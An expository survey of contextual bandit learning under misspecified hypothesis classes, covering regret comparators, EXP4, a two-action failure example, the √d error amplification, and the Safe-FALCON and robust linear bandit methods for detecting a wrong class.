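# Choosing among hypothesis classes in interactive learning when none may be correct

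## Learning by acting, hypothesis classes and regret

In interactive learning, a learner's own choices determine the data it receives. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, divides the field into active learning, where the learner picks which examples someone should label, and sequential decision making, where it repeatedly takes an action and observes what follows. A learner that acts interprets the outcomes using a hypothesis class, a set of candidate explanations specified in advance, which may not include the correct one. Much of the theory of how to act sensibly despite this starts from bandit problems, the simplest setting in which the difficulty arises.

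### Bandits with and without contexts

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among K actions, or arms, over T rounds. In each round the learner picks one action and receives its reward, usually a number between 0 and 1, but doesn't see the rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, but the original motivation was clinical trials, which Thompson had in mind when he took up the problem in 1933 (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). A doctor has K treatments for a disease, gives one to each patient who arrives, and sees how that patient fares, but not how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

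The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost relative to some stated comparator. In the plain bandit the comparator is the best single action. If μ(a) is the average reward of action a and μ* the highest such average, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)].

The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the average stays constant because the learner keeps making the same mistake.

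*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) begins with a simple method that tries each of K treatments N times, then gives the one with the best average to the rest of the T patients. A larger N gives more patients inferior treatments but lowers the risk of settling on the wrong one. The error in each average shrinks like √(log T / N), so regret is about NK + T·√(log T / N), and the best choice of N makes it of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). Algorithms that shift gradually from exploring to exploiting reduce regret to about √(KT), which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor. For a million patients, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

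In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each choice, such as the patient's age and test results, then picks one of the K actions and observes only that action's reward. The goal is to find a good policy, a rule that assigns an action to every context. Slivkins shows that running a separate bandit for each context gives regret of order √(KT·|X|·ln T), where |X| is the number of possible contexts. With thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are more than a billion contexts, and hardly any of them will come up twice. The learner therefore has to generalise from one patient to another, which requires assumptions.

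### Hypothesis classes and two kinds of regret

Those assumptions take the form of a hypothesis class, which is the set of reward models, environment models or policies that the learner considers. A reward model f predicts the reward f(x, a) of action a in context x, and its corresponding policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A class might contain all linear functions of d features, or all decision trees of a certain depth.

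A problem is realizable when the true hypothesis lies in the class. For reward models, the true hypothesis is the function f*(x, a) that gives the average reward of each action a in each context x. Realizability is still the default assumption. For example, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) assumes it except where stated otherwise. When realizability fails, the class is misspecified, and the misspecification level ε is the distance between the true hypothesis and the closest member of the class. Some results measure this distance in the worst case over contexts and actions, others on average.

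Models are usually misspecified in practice. Guo and Xu (2025) give several reasons in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*: people rarely know the process that generates the rewards, relevant features go unobserved or are measured with error, and practitioners often choose a simple model on purpose because it is more stable when data are scarce.

A small example shows what a wrong class does to the meaning of regret. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, half the patients are young and half old, and the chances of recovery are these:

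| Patients | Drug A | Drug B | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.3 | A |
| Old | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| All | 0.6 | 0.5 | depends on age |

Suppose also that the doctor's class contains just two policies, "always A" and "always B". A doctor who gives everyone drug A from the first day has zero regret relative to the best policy in the class. But the best policy of all gives A to the young and B to the old, and it cures 80% of patients, while "always A" cures 60%. Relative to that policy, the same doctor's regret is 0.2 recoveries per patient, or 200 after a thousand patients and 2,000 after ten thousand. The strength of a low-regret guarantee therefore depends on its comparator, and many of the strongest guarantees in the field use the weaker comparator, the best policy in a class.

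The misspecification level in the example also depends on the measure. Among reward models that assign each drug one number regardless of age, the best predicts 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Its largest error is 0.3, and its average error is 0.25 if each age group gets the two drugs equally often. If everyone gets drug A, the average error is 0.3. The average error depends on how actions are chosen, and in interactive learning the learner chooses them.

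### Small classes and large ones

When contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the two regrets differ by a simple amount. Write V* for the average reward of the best policy of all, and V_Π for that of the best policy in the class Π. Then, in expectation,

regret to the best policy of all = regret to the best policy in Π + T·(V* − V_Π).

The gap V* − V_Π is the approximation error, and more data does not reduce it. The regret to the best policy in Π reflects estimation error, the reward lost while learning which policy in the class is best. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, describe the choice of a class as a trade-off between the two errors. A doctor who adds the age-dependent policies eliminates the approximation error but has to tell apart four candidates instead of two.

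Having more policies to choose from slows learning because each policy's estimated value carries some random error, and the more policies there are, the more likely it is that a bad one looks good by chance. Slivkins shows that after N rounds of random exploration, the estimates for all policies in Π are simultaneously accurate to within about √(K·log(T·|Π|) / N), which depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

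The same logarithm appears in the standard rates. Under realizability, the best achievable regret is of order √(T·complexity), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. Foster and colleagues measure complexity as log|F| for a finite class F of reward models and as d for linear models with d features. For K actions and a finite class, Qin and Zhang give the rate as √(KT·log|F|). Increasing the number of hypotheses from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm, so regret grows by a factor of only 1.4.

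Up to a point, a class can therefore be large without weakening the bound much. But rich classes are larger than intuition suggests. With two drugs and thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient, the logarithm of the number of possible policies is about 740 million. The class of all these policies has no approximation error, but the bound is uninformative until well over a billion patients have been treated.

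When a hypothesis class is small and slightly wrong, the resulting loss becomes noticeable only after many rounds. For linear models with d features and a worst-case error of ε, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a regret bound of order d√T·log T + ε√d·T over T rounds. The first term is regret from learning, and the second is regret from the model's error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term exceeds the first after about d/ε² rounds, which is 4,000 rounds for ten features and an error of 0.05.

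*Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) proves that agnostic algorithms, which do not assume realizability, can need far more queries than necessary when the class is correct. Consider a learner that must find the best of n options from noiseless observations and allows for the class being wrong about one option. For some classes, it needs nearly n queries (n divided by a logarithm) even though the class is correct, while a learner that assumes the class is correct needs only a constant number, however large n is. The result concerns specially built classes, so it does not show that every agnostic method is this inefficient, but it does show that guarding against a wrong class sometimes requires extra queries.

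### EXP4 and adversarial payoffs

The standard agnostic algorithm for contextual bandits is EXP4, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002. It works with a finite class Π of policies and makes no claim about how rewards arise. Each policy starts with the same weight. Following the account in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, who count losses instead of rewards, every round then goes like this:

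1. Each policy recommends an action for the current context.
2. The learner draws an action at random, with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
3. The learner observes the loss of that action and divides it by the probability of having drawn it. Every other action gets an estimated loss of zero.
4. Each policy takes on the estimated loss of the action it recommended.
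5. The learner multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), for a fixed learning rate η, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

The division in step 3 makes up for the missing observations. If the learner gives drug A with probability 0.2 and its loss is 1, the estimate is 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. The division also makes the estimates noisy. Regret to the best policy in Π is at most ln|Π|/η + ηKT/2, where the first term covers the search for a good policy and the second covers the noise. The bound is smallest when η makes the two terms equal, which gives √(2KT·ln|Π|). For two drugs, a thousand policies and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 526, or 0.05 per patient.

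Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the best possible rate is √(KT·log(|Π|/K)) when there are at least as many policies as actions and T is large enough, so EXP4 is close to optimal. In practice, EXP4 can require too much computation because it updates every policy in every round. A more fundamental limitation is that its regret is measured only against the best policy in the class. If the class contained only "always A" and "always B", EXP4 would come to favour drug A and keep losing 0.2 recoveries per patient.

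EXP4's guarantee covers adversarial payoffs as well as stochastic ones. Each action's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution in a stochastic bandit, but may follow any sequence in an adversarial one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round. The comparator is then the action or policy that did best in hindsight. The learner has to randomise, because an owner who can predict its choices can make each of them lose. There may also be no fixed reward function for a model to get right, in which case the class serves only as a benchmark.

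Regret compares the gambler's winnings with what one machine paid over the actual rounds. This comparison is harder to interpret when the owner changes the payouts in response to the gambler's past play, because a gambler who had stayed at that machine would have seen different payouts.

### What partial feedback changes

EXP4 has to estimate losses because it works under bandit feedback, where it observes only the payoff of the action taken. Under full information, the learner observes the payoff of every action after each round, just as an investor who buys one stock can look up the prices of all the others. For a single finite class, the difference is a modest factor of √K. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, give the rate as √(T·ln|Π|) under full information and √(KT·ln|Π|) under bandit feedback.

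The comparison of several classes suffers far more. In supervised learning, where the learner has a fixed set of labelled examples, the standard way to handle doubt about a class is cross-validation, which fits each class on part of the data and scores them all on the same remaining data. Full-information learners that act round by round can do nearly as well. Foster and colleagues note that, with a sequence of nested classes, each containing the one before it, such a learner can compete with the m-th class with only an extra log m inside the square root of its regret bound.

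A learner with bandit feedback has no such common test set. It sees only the consequences of its own choices, and Guo and Xu point out that these observations are not independent draws even when the patients are, because each action depends on earlier observations. A doctor who has given only drug A has no evidence about drug B, so no number of patient records will let her evaluate a policy that gives B to older patients. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of the chosen action, as EXP4 does, corrects the comparison if every action keeps some chance of being chosen. But if only one patient in a hundred receives a drug, each estimate of its loss is either zero or a hundred times the observed loss, and a usable average requires a great many patients.

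More exploration would help, but it adds regret. Foster and colleagues explain that the right amount depends on the class, and that a learner does worse by exploring either too much or too little. A doctor who explores enough to judge a rich class has already explored too much if the simple one was right. Zhu proves that the penalty for not knowing the right class is polynomial in interactive learning, compared with logarithmic in supervised learning.

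### The fallback

Often the learner also has a fallback, also called a baseline or default, which is a known action or policy that performs acceptably and that the learner can return to. For the doctor, it is the standard treatment. A fallback is appealing because confidence in it rests on its track record and requires no hypothesis class. It also provides another comparator for regret. If drug B is the standard treatment, the doctor who always gives A achieves 0.1 more recoveries per patient than the fallback, but 0.2 fewer than the best policy overall. Some learners must keep their losses relative to the fallback within a limit at all times, including while they explore.

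A learner that wants to hedge therefore has to decide which class to use. A small class may make it do worse in every round, while a large one may take too long to learn. The learner also has to judge whether any of its classes can be trusted, using evidence that depends on its own choices. If none can, it still has to act in the next round, whether by returning to the fallback, asking someone who knows better, or using less specific hypotheses.

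## How a wrong hypothesis class misleads a learner that acts

A wrong hypothesis class can do more damage to a learner that acts than to one that works from a fixed data set, because the model the acting learner fits determines which data it collects next. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The class contains a model that leads to optimal choices, and standard algorithms find that model but then move away from it.

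### The two-action example

The context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has an average reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always has an average reward of 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise, which averages 0.75 per round. The learner assumes that each action's average reward is a straight-line function of x and fits one line per action by least squares. Action 1's average reward is a step function of x, which no straight line can match, so the problem is not realizable.

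If the learner starts by trying both actions at random, its data on action 1 cover the whole range of contexts, and the best line through them is 1.5x − 0.25. This line is wrong at nearly every x. It predicts −0.25 at x = 0, where the truth is 0, and 1.25 at x = 1, where the truth is 1. But it crosses 0.5, the predicted reward of action 2, at x = 0.5, so a learner that follows it acts optimally.

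Acting optimally then changes the data, because the learner now takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, where the action's mean reward is always 1. The best line through these observations is the constant 1. A learner that extends this line to contexts below 0.5 takes action 1 there too and loses 0.5 in half of the rounds, or 0.25 per round on average. Those mistakes produce observations of action 1 at low values of x, so the next fit returns to 1.5x − 0.25 and the cycle repeats.

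| Where the learner tried action 1 | Line fitted to action 1 | Policy that follows | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all values of x | 1.5x − 0.25 | Action 1 above 0.5, action 2 below | 0.75 |
| Only above 0.5 | 1 | Action 1 everywhere | 0.50 |

The learner cannot tell from the quality of its fit that anything is wrong. Apart from noise, the constant 1 fits the skewed data perfectly, while 1.5x − 0.25 fits the evenly spread data rather badly.

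Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, simulated the example 50 times with FALCON+, an algorithm whose regret is optimal when the class is correct. FALCON+ works in epochs that double in length. In each epoch it fits a reward model to the previous epoch's data, then draws actions at random, favouring those with higher predicted rewards more strongly in later epochs. For about seven epochs its choices were close to uniformly random, so the fits were good. In epoch 8 it followed a good fit closely and did well, but the skewed data this produced led to a bad fit for epoch 9. The data from epoch 9's mistakes then led to a good fit for epoch 10. Individual runs kept swinging between very low and very high regret. Regret per round, averaged over the runs, fell at first and then rose.

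The oscillation is so sharp because FALCON+ discards older data. LinUCB, another standard algorithm, keeps all its data and fails more gradually. It maintains a confidence set of the hypotheses still compatible with the data at a chosen error probability, and takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any hypothesis in the set. In the 2020 simulations, LinUCB updated its model every 100 observations and was nearly optimal after a few hundred. Its regret per round, averaged over 100 runs, then rose as the data from its own good policy pulled the model away from that policy.

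A learner of this kind can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Suppose it takes action 1 whenever x is above 0.42. The best-fitting line through the resulting data crosses 0.5 at about x = 0.42, so the learner keeps the same policy. It loses 0.5 whenever x falls between 0.42 and 0.5, which averages about 0.04 per round, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

Confidence sets don't protect a learner from a wrong hypothesis class. They account for noise in the rewards but not for the possibility that every hypothesis in the class is wrong, so they shrink as data accumulate whether or not they contain the truth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also construct problems in which the best model in the class is arbitrarily close to the truth on average, yet LinUCB's confidence intervals converge to a policy with high regret when it is given data from the optimal policy.

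### Worst-case and average misspecification

To say how much a wrong class costs in general, one has to measure how wrong it is. As before, f*(x, a) is the true average reward of action a in context x, and F is the class of reward models. The worst-case misspecification level is

ε = min over f in F of [ max over x and a of |f(x, a) − f*(x, a)| ].

The misspecification level of a hypothesis class is the smallest worst-case error that any model in the class achieves. In the two-action example it is 0.5, because the true reward of action 1 jumps by 1 at x = 0.5, and any straight line must miss by at least 0.5 on one side of the jump.

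A single odd context can make the worst-case level large even if it almost never comes up. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, therefore use an average over the contexts x₁, …, x_T that actually arise:

ε_avg = min over f in F of √( (1/T) · Σ_t max over a of (f(x_t, a) − f*(x_t, a))² ).

This level never exceeds the worst-case one, and in the example it is about 0.25 over a long run. It averages over contexts but counts the worst action in each. An average over only the actions the learner took would be misleading, since it is zero when the learner has tried action 1 only above 0.5. The 2021 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also averages over contexts, but takes the worst case afterwards, over all the ways a learner might use the class to choose actions. In the example, this measure is also 0.25.

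### Why a small error grows by a factor of √d

If the worst-case level is ε and the learner knew the closest model in its class, it would lose at most 2ε per round by following that model, because errors of at most ε can only reverse the order of two actions whose rewards are within 2ε of each other. But the learner has to find a good model from its observations, and this makes the loss much larger. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that for linear models with d features, the loss is of order ε√d per round, or ε√d·T over T rounds.

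The factor √d comes from extrapolation. Take d = 100 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the learner has measured the 100 actions that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each measurement gives it one coefficient of the linear model, with an error of up to 0.01. For an action whose features all equal 0.1, it then predicts a reward of 0.1 times the sum of the 100 coefficients. If the errors are all 0.01 in size and have the same sign, they shift the prediction by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times the error in any one measurement. With d features, d errors of size ε, each multiplied by 1/√d, add up to ε√d.

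A better choice of measurements can keep the amplification near √d, whatever the features are. Lattimore and colleagues prove that one can always choose at most 4d·log log d + 16 actions so that least squares fitted to them amplifies the error by no more than √(2d). If a learner measures these actions without noise and picks the action with the highest prediction, its choice is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the learner measures about 630 actions and ends up within about 0.30 of the best, even if there are billions of actions.

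Achieving much more accuracy than this can be infeasible. The proof builds on an argument by Du and colleagues and hides one good action among many. A d-dimensional space can contain only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Each of K actions has one of these nearly perpendicular directions as its features. The good action gives a reward of δ, and all the others give exactly 0. A linear model that points in the good action's direction predicts δ for that action and almost 0 for the rest, so the rewards are nearly linear. This doesn't help the learner find the good action, because it sees only zeros until it happens to try that action, which takes (K + 1)/2 attempts on average.

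In this construction, an error of ε causes a loss of δ = ε·√((d − 1)/(8·ln K)) per round for as long as the search lasts. Apart from logarithms, this matches the upper bound when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. The lower bound is better evidence for how the loss grows with the number of features than for its size in a particular problem, where the logarithm and the constant matter. With 100 features, an error of 0.01 and 10,000 actions, the proven loss is only 0.012 per round for about 5,000 rounds, while ε√d is 0.1.

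The same trade-off between accuracy and data appears in reinforcement learning, where actions also affect what happens later. According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), a reinforcement learner can need exponentially many samples to get within order ε of the best policy, but with a simulator it needs only polynomially many to get within order ε√d.

A wrong hypothesis class does less harm in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues give the average squared error of a linear model, fitted to n independent examples and tested on new cases from the same source, as roughly d/n + ε², where d does not multiply ε. Large errors on a few unusual cases hardly affect this average. But a learner that acts looks for the action with the highest prediction, which may well be an unusual case whose errors happen to add up to an overestimate.

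When d = 100, a model error of ε = 0.01 can cause a loss of about a tenth of the reward scale in every round. By the earlier estimate of d/ε² rounds, the accumulated loss exceeds the regret from learning after about a million rounds.

### Paying the price without knowing ε

When the same actions are available in every round, Lattimore and colleagues achieve this price, up to a logarithm, with an algorithm called phased elimination:

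1. The learner selects a well-spread set of the actions still in play.
2. It takes each of them a planned number of times and fits a linear model to the rewards.
3. It discards every action whose predicted reward is clearly below the highest prediction.
4. It doubles the length of the phase and starts again with the actions that are left.

Regret is of order √(dT·log(KT)) + ε√d·T·log T. The log T factor in the second term arises because, in each phase, the learner can discard the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by up to order ε√d. If the learner knows ε, it can widen the margin in step 3 so that it almost certainly never discards the best action, which removes the log T factor.

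This method does not carry over easily to contextual problems, where the available actions change from round to round, and plain LinUCB can fail badly on them. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features whose true coefficients are ½ and −½. During the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action available at a time, with features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even ones. If the linear model were exact, the rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2, but misspecification shifts them by ε, to −ε/2 and ε/2. The learner therefore infers coefficients close to −½ and ½, with the signs reversed. In the second half, it can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take an action with features (2, 1), for a reward of 0.5. It predicts a reward of about −0.5 for this action, so it does nothing and loses 0.5 in every remaining round. This happens however small ε is, as long as the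 first half is long enough, because the rewards in that half shrink in proportion to the error. Adding an extra exploration bonus to LinUCB fixes the problem, but calculating that bonus requires knowing ε.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues showed that a learner can do as well without knowing ε, which had been an open question. Their algorithm has regret of order d√T·log T + ε√d·T for any sequence of contexts, where ε is their average measure of misspecification. A learner cannot estimate ε directly, because ε depends on the true rewards of actions that the learner has not taken. The algorithm instead runs several copies of a base learner, each tuned to a different guess at ε, under a meta-algorithm that learns which copy performs best. For a choice among K separate actions with general reward models, the corresponding regret from misspecification is ε√K·T.

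Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no algorithm that chooses its actions through the models in its class can improve on the factor √K by more than a constant. Their proof uses K actions, each of which earns a reward in a separate 1/K of the contexts, and a class of models that ignore the context. Every action then looks equally good on average, and the learner cannot represent the policy that matches actions to contexts. Part of the factor therefore comes from the limit on which policies the class can represent, as with the doctor whose only policies were "always A" and "always B".

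Not knowing ε is a more serious problem when the learner has to stop and announce an answer. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a learner that must find, with a set level of confidence, every action within a given tolerance of the best. Without an upper limit on the model's error, it does effectively no better than a learner that treats the actions as unrelated. This is compatible with the result of Foster, Gentile and colleagues, because their guarantee weakens as ε grows and their learner never has to say how large ε is. A learner that must declare its answer correct with 95% confidence needs to know how large the model's error could be.

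### Wrong values and wrong decisions

All of these losses are worst cases. A learner loses reward only if its errors change which action it takes, so a large gap in reward between the best and second-best actions gives it some protection. Let Δ be the smallest such gap in any round. If the predictions are off by about ε√d and Δ is well above that, the best action still has the highest predicted reward.

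*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a threshold for the worst-case error ε in terms of the sub-optimality gap Δ and the number of features d. When ε is below order Δ/√d, a learner can keep its total regret to order d²/Δ with high probability, however many rounds it plays. When ε is above that order, there are problems that no learner can solve efficiently. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the regret guarantee requires a gap above about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

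Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, ignores most of its data and refits its model only on rounds in which its reward estimate for the chosen action was still quite uncertain. The number of such rounds is limited, so small systematic errors cannot accumulate indefinitely. DS-OFUL needs Δ as an input, but Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same order of regret without it. The constants in the DS-OFUL theorem are large. With 100 features and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.0003, even if the gap is as large as possible and there is no noise. The threshold is therefore more useful for understanding how the error, the gap and the number of features trade off than for certifying a particular system.

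In the two-action example, the worst-case error is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold Δ/√d = 0.25. The gap Δ is 0.5 in every context, and d is 4 because the two lines have two coefficients each.

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) shows that an error that is large relative to the gap need not be harmful either. Suppose two actions have rewards of 20 and 18, and the learner's model has a single unknown number θ and predicts 3θ for action 1 and θ for action 2. The larger of the two prediction errors is smallest at θ = 9.5, where the model predicts 28.5 and 9.5. It is then off by 8.5 on both actions, more than four times the gap of 2. If rewards are free of noise, least squares always gives a θ between 20/3 and 18, depending on how often the learner has tried each action. Every positive θ ranks action 1 first, so the learner always picks the better action.

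If the rewards are 18 and 20 instead, the model's fitted θ is still positive, so the learner still prefers action 1 and now loses 2 in every round. The worst-case error has grown only from 8.5 to 10.5. The loss depends on whether the model's errors lead the learner towards the best action or away from it, which ε does not measure.

Banerjee and Gopalan generalise the example by defining a robust observation region. A problem lies in this region if the least-squares fit to the true average rewards ranks the best action first no matter how the learner divides its rounds among the actions. For linear models with d features, it is enough to check the fits that exactly match the average rewards of d actions, because every other least-squares fit is a weighted average of these. In the example with rewards of 20 and 18, the fits to check are θ = 20/3 and θ = 18. In contextual problems, the same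 fit must rank the best action first in every context.

Under this condition, standard algorithms work unchanged. One is ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε (here not the misspecification level) and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If ε is 1/√t in round t, its regret is of order √T. LinUCB's regret is also of order √T if the problem is not right at the edge of the region, because the noise in the estimates eventually becomes too small to push them out. Neither result limits the size of the misspecification. In the AISTATS 2026 version of their paper, Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that such conditions help explain why methods with crude value estimates often work well in practice.

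Their distinction between wrong values and wrong decisions also explains the failure in the two-action example. The line 1.5x − 0.25 leads to the right decisions even though its values are wrong. The constant 1 is accurate wherever the learner has recently tried action 1, but it leads to wrong decisions everywhere else. The learner fits one line or the other depending on where it has taken action 1, so the example fails Banerjee and Gopalan's test, which requires the right ranking under every pattern of sampling.

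A learner cannot run that test beforehand because the test requires the true rewards, but it can track the rewards it earns. In the example, these drop from 0.75 to 0.5 per round when the fit goes wrong. Safe-FALCON, a modified version of FALCON+, uses such drops to detect that its hypothesis class has failed.

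## Detecting a wrong class and reverting to a safe policy

Safe-FALCON uses its fitted models to choose actions as long as its total reward stays close to what it would expect if the model class were correct. If the reward falls too far below that level, the algorithm permanently returns to the policy it used in an earlier, more successful epoch. It fits its models by ordinary regression and does not need to know the misspecification level ε.

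### How Safe-FALCON works

The user supplies an error probability δ, the length τ₁ of the first epoch and an estimation rate ξ. The estimation rate limits how much worse a model fitted to n observations can be, in mean squared error, than the best model in the class. For linear models with d features, it is roughly d/n. With K actions, the procedure of Krishnamurthy and colleagues runs as follows:

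1. As in FALCON+, epochs double in length, and at the start of each one the learner fits a reward model f to the previous epoch's data.
2. In each round, it finds the action â with the highest predicted reward. Every other action a gets probability 1/(K + γ·(f(x, â) − f(x, a))), and â gets the rest.
3. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of the epoch, and again at its end, the learner compares its total reward so far with a lower limit L_t.
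4. If the total is below the limit, the learner stops fitting models and follows a safe policy in all remaining rounds.

The parameter γ equals √(K/(8ξ)), so it grows as the epochs get longer and the fits get more precise. With two actions and a predicted gap of 0.2 between them, the learner picks the action that looks worse 25% of the time when γ is 10, 4.5% when γ is 100 and 0.5% when γ is 1,000. A richer class has a larger ξ and therefore a smaller γ, which keeps the learner exploring for longer.

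To pick the safe policy, the learner computes a lower bound on the expected reward of each completed epoch m, which had n_m rounds:

l_m = (average reward in epoch m) − √(ln(m²/δ′) / (2n_m)), with δ′ = δ/13.

The safe policy is the set of action probabilities from the epoch with the highest lower bound. The subtracted term is smaller for longer epochs, so a longer epoch can have a higher bound despite a lower average reward. If δ is 0.05 and τ₁ is 2, an epoch of 64 rounds with an average reward of 0.78 has a lower bound of about 0.51, while a later epoch of 1,024 rounds with an average of 0.72 has one of about 0.65.

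The test uses the same bounds. Let l be the highest of them so far. Some policy has almost certainly earned at least l per round on average, so the best policy of all must earn at least that much too. If the class were correct, the learner's total reward after t rounds would therefore be at least t·l, minus an allowance for learning and an allowance for noise. This gives the limit

L_t = t·l − τ₁ − 20.3·√K·Σ√ξᵢ − √(2t·ln(⌈m + log₂τ₁⌉³/δ′)).

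The term τ₁ covers the first epoch, when the learner has no model yet. The sum covers regret from learning in later epochs, where ξᵢ is the estimation rate of the model used in round i. The last term covers noise.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a version with a second check, which makes the same comparison for the average reward within the current epoch. This check can react sooner because good earlier epochs can't offset a bad one. In 50 runs of the two-action example with straight-line models, the average regret per round did not rise in later epochs as it had under FALCON+. The learner detected the problem some time after epoch 12, although FALCON+ had produced its first bad fit in epoch 9. Regret per round then stayed constant in each run, because the learner stops improving once it switches to the safe policy.

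Ending the oscillation also matters for analysing the data afterwards. Guo and Xu show that the policies of standard bandit algorithms may never converge when the reward model is wrong, which can invalidate later confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. In the 2026 version of their paper, they develop inference methods that do not assume a correct reward model, either for choosing actions or for the analysis.

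Safe-FALCON has to find its safe policy by experimenting, whereas a fallback such as the doctor's standard treatment is available from the first patient. In its early epochs, Safe-FALCON chooses almost at random, so it may do much worse than the standard treatment. Its design also doesn't ensure that the policy it eventually returns to is better than the standard treatment.

### Why the loss stays limited

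The proof bounds a fitted model's mean squared error by ε² + ξ, where ε is the average misspecification level and ξ shrinks as the epochs get longer. While ξ is larger than ε², the error is at most 2ξ, twice the bound for a correct class. The standard analysis of FALCON+ then still works if γ is smaller by a factor of √2, and regret per round is of order √(Kξ), as it would be if the class were correct.

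This continues until ξ has fallen to about ε², when regret per round is of order ε√K. More precisely, in that epoch the lower bound l_m is within (20.3√K + √2)·ε of the best policy's average reward. In later epochs the learner explores less, and the wrong class can start to seriously hurt the learner's performance.

The learner can't detect this point because ε is unknown. But the test almost never fails before then, so the good epoch is among the candidates for the safe policy. If the test fails later, the learner returns to a policy whose lower bound is at least as high as that epoch's. If it doesn't fail, the total reward is close enough to t·l to keep the average loss at order ε√K, apart from regret due to learning. The loss between two checks is also limited, because the policy is fixed within an epoch and the time of each check is at most about twice that of the previous one.

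The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(T) ≤ C·(ε√K·T + √K·Σ√ξ_t),

where C is a constant and the comparator is the best policy of all, not just the best in the class. When ξ is proportional to complexity/n, the second term is of order √(KT·complexity), ignoring logarithms. This is the optimal rate for a correct class, so the hedge does not change the order of regret when it turns out to be unnecessary. Meta-algorithms that run several learners with different guesses at ε achieve a similar bound, but Safe-FALCON needs only one learner and saves a factor of √(log T).

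The bound requires contexts and rewards to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1. It also requires a known rate ξ that holds however actions are chosen through the class. If the user sets ξ too low, the learner explores too little and may raise false alarms. If ξ is too high, the test may rarely fail.

The constants in the theorem are so large that, with two actions, its bound on the safe policy's loss is about 30ε per round, which is useful only if ε is below about 0.033. In the two-action example ε is 0.25, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, although the algorithm worked in simulation. I take the theorem as evidence for how the loss grows with ε and K, and the simulation as evidence, from a single example, that the method can work when ε is large.

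The matching lower bound comes from the problem described earlier, in which the right action depends on the context but the models ignore the context. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, each action earns 1/3 in its own tenth of the contexts and nothing elsewhere. The best policy earns 0.33 per round, while every policy that ignores the context earns 0.033. The difference of 0.3 equals ε√(K − 1), and more data does not reduce it.

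This result applies to algorithms whose rule for choosing actions depends on the context only through models in the class, and to algorithms that pick among such rules at random. It covers ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and follows it. For algorithms based on confidence sets, such as LinUCB, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give only an informal argument. The result does not apply to agnostic methods, such as EXP4, that search directly over a separate set of policies.

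Qin and Zhang do not use a test. They include the worst-case misspecification level in the parameter that controls exploration, so the learner never relies too heavily on its model. But their method needs a value for this level in advance, which Safe-FALCON was designed to work without.

### Testing for linearity first

An earlier approach tests the class once, at the beginning, and then commits to a learner. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) considers N actions, each with d fixed features. If rewards are linear in the features, OFUL, which uses confidence sets as LinUCB does, has regret of order d√T. UCB ignores the features and estimates each action separately, so its regret is of order √(NT). This is much worse when there are many actions, but it holds even if rewards are not linear in the features.

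Robust Linear Bandit first takes d + 1 of the actions k times each. It fits a linear model to the first d actions and uses it to predict an interval for the reward of the last one. It then compares this interval with one computed from the last action's observed rewards. If the two overlap, it runs OFUL for all remaining rounds, and otherwise it runs UCB.

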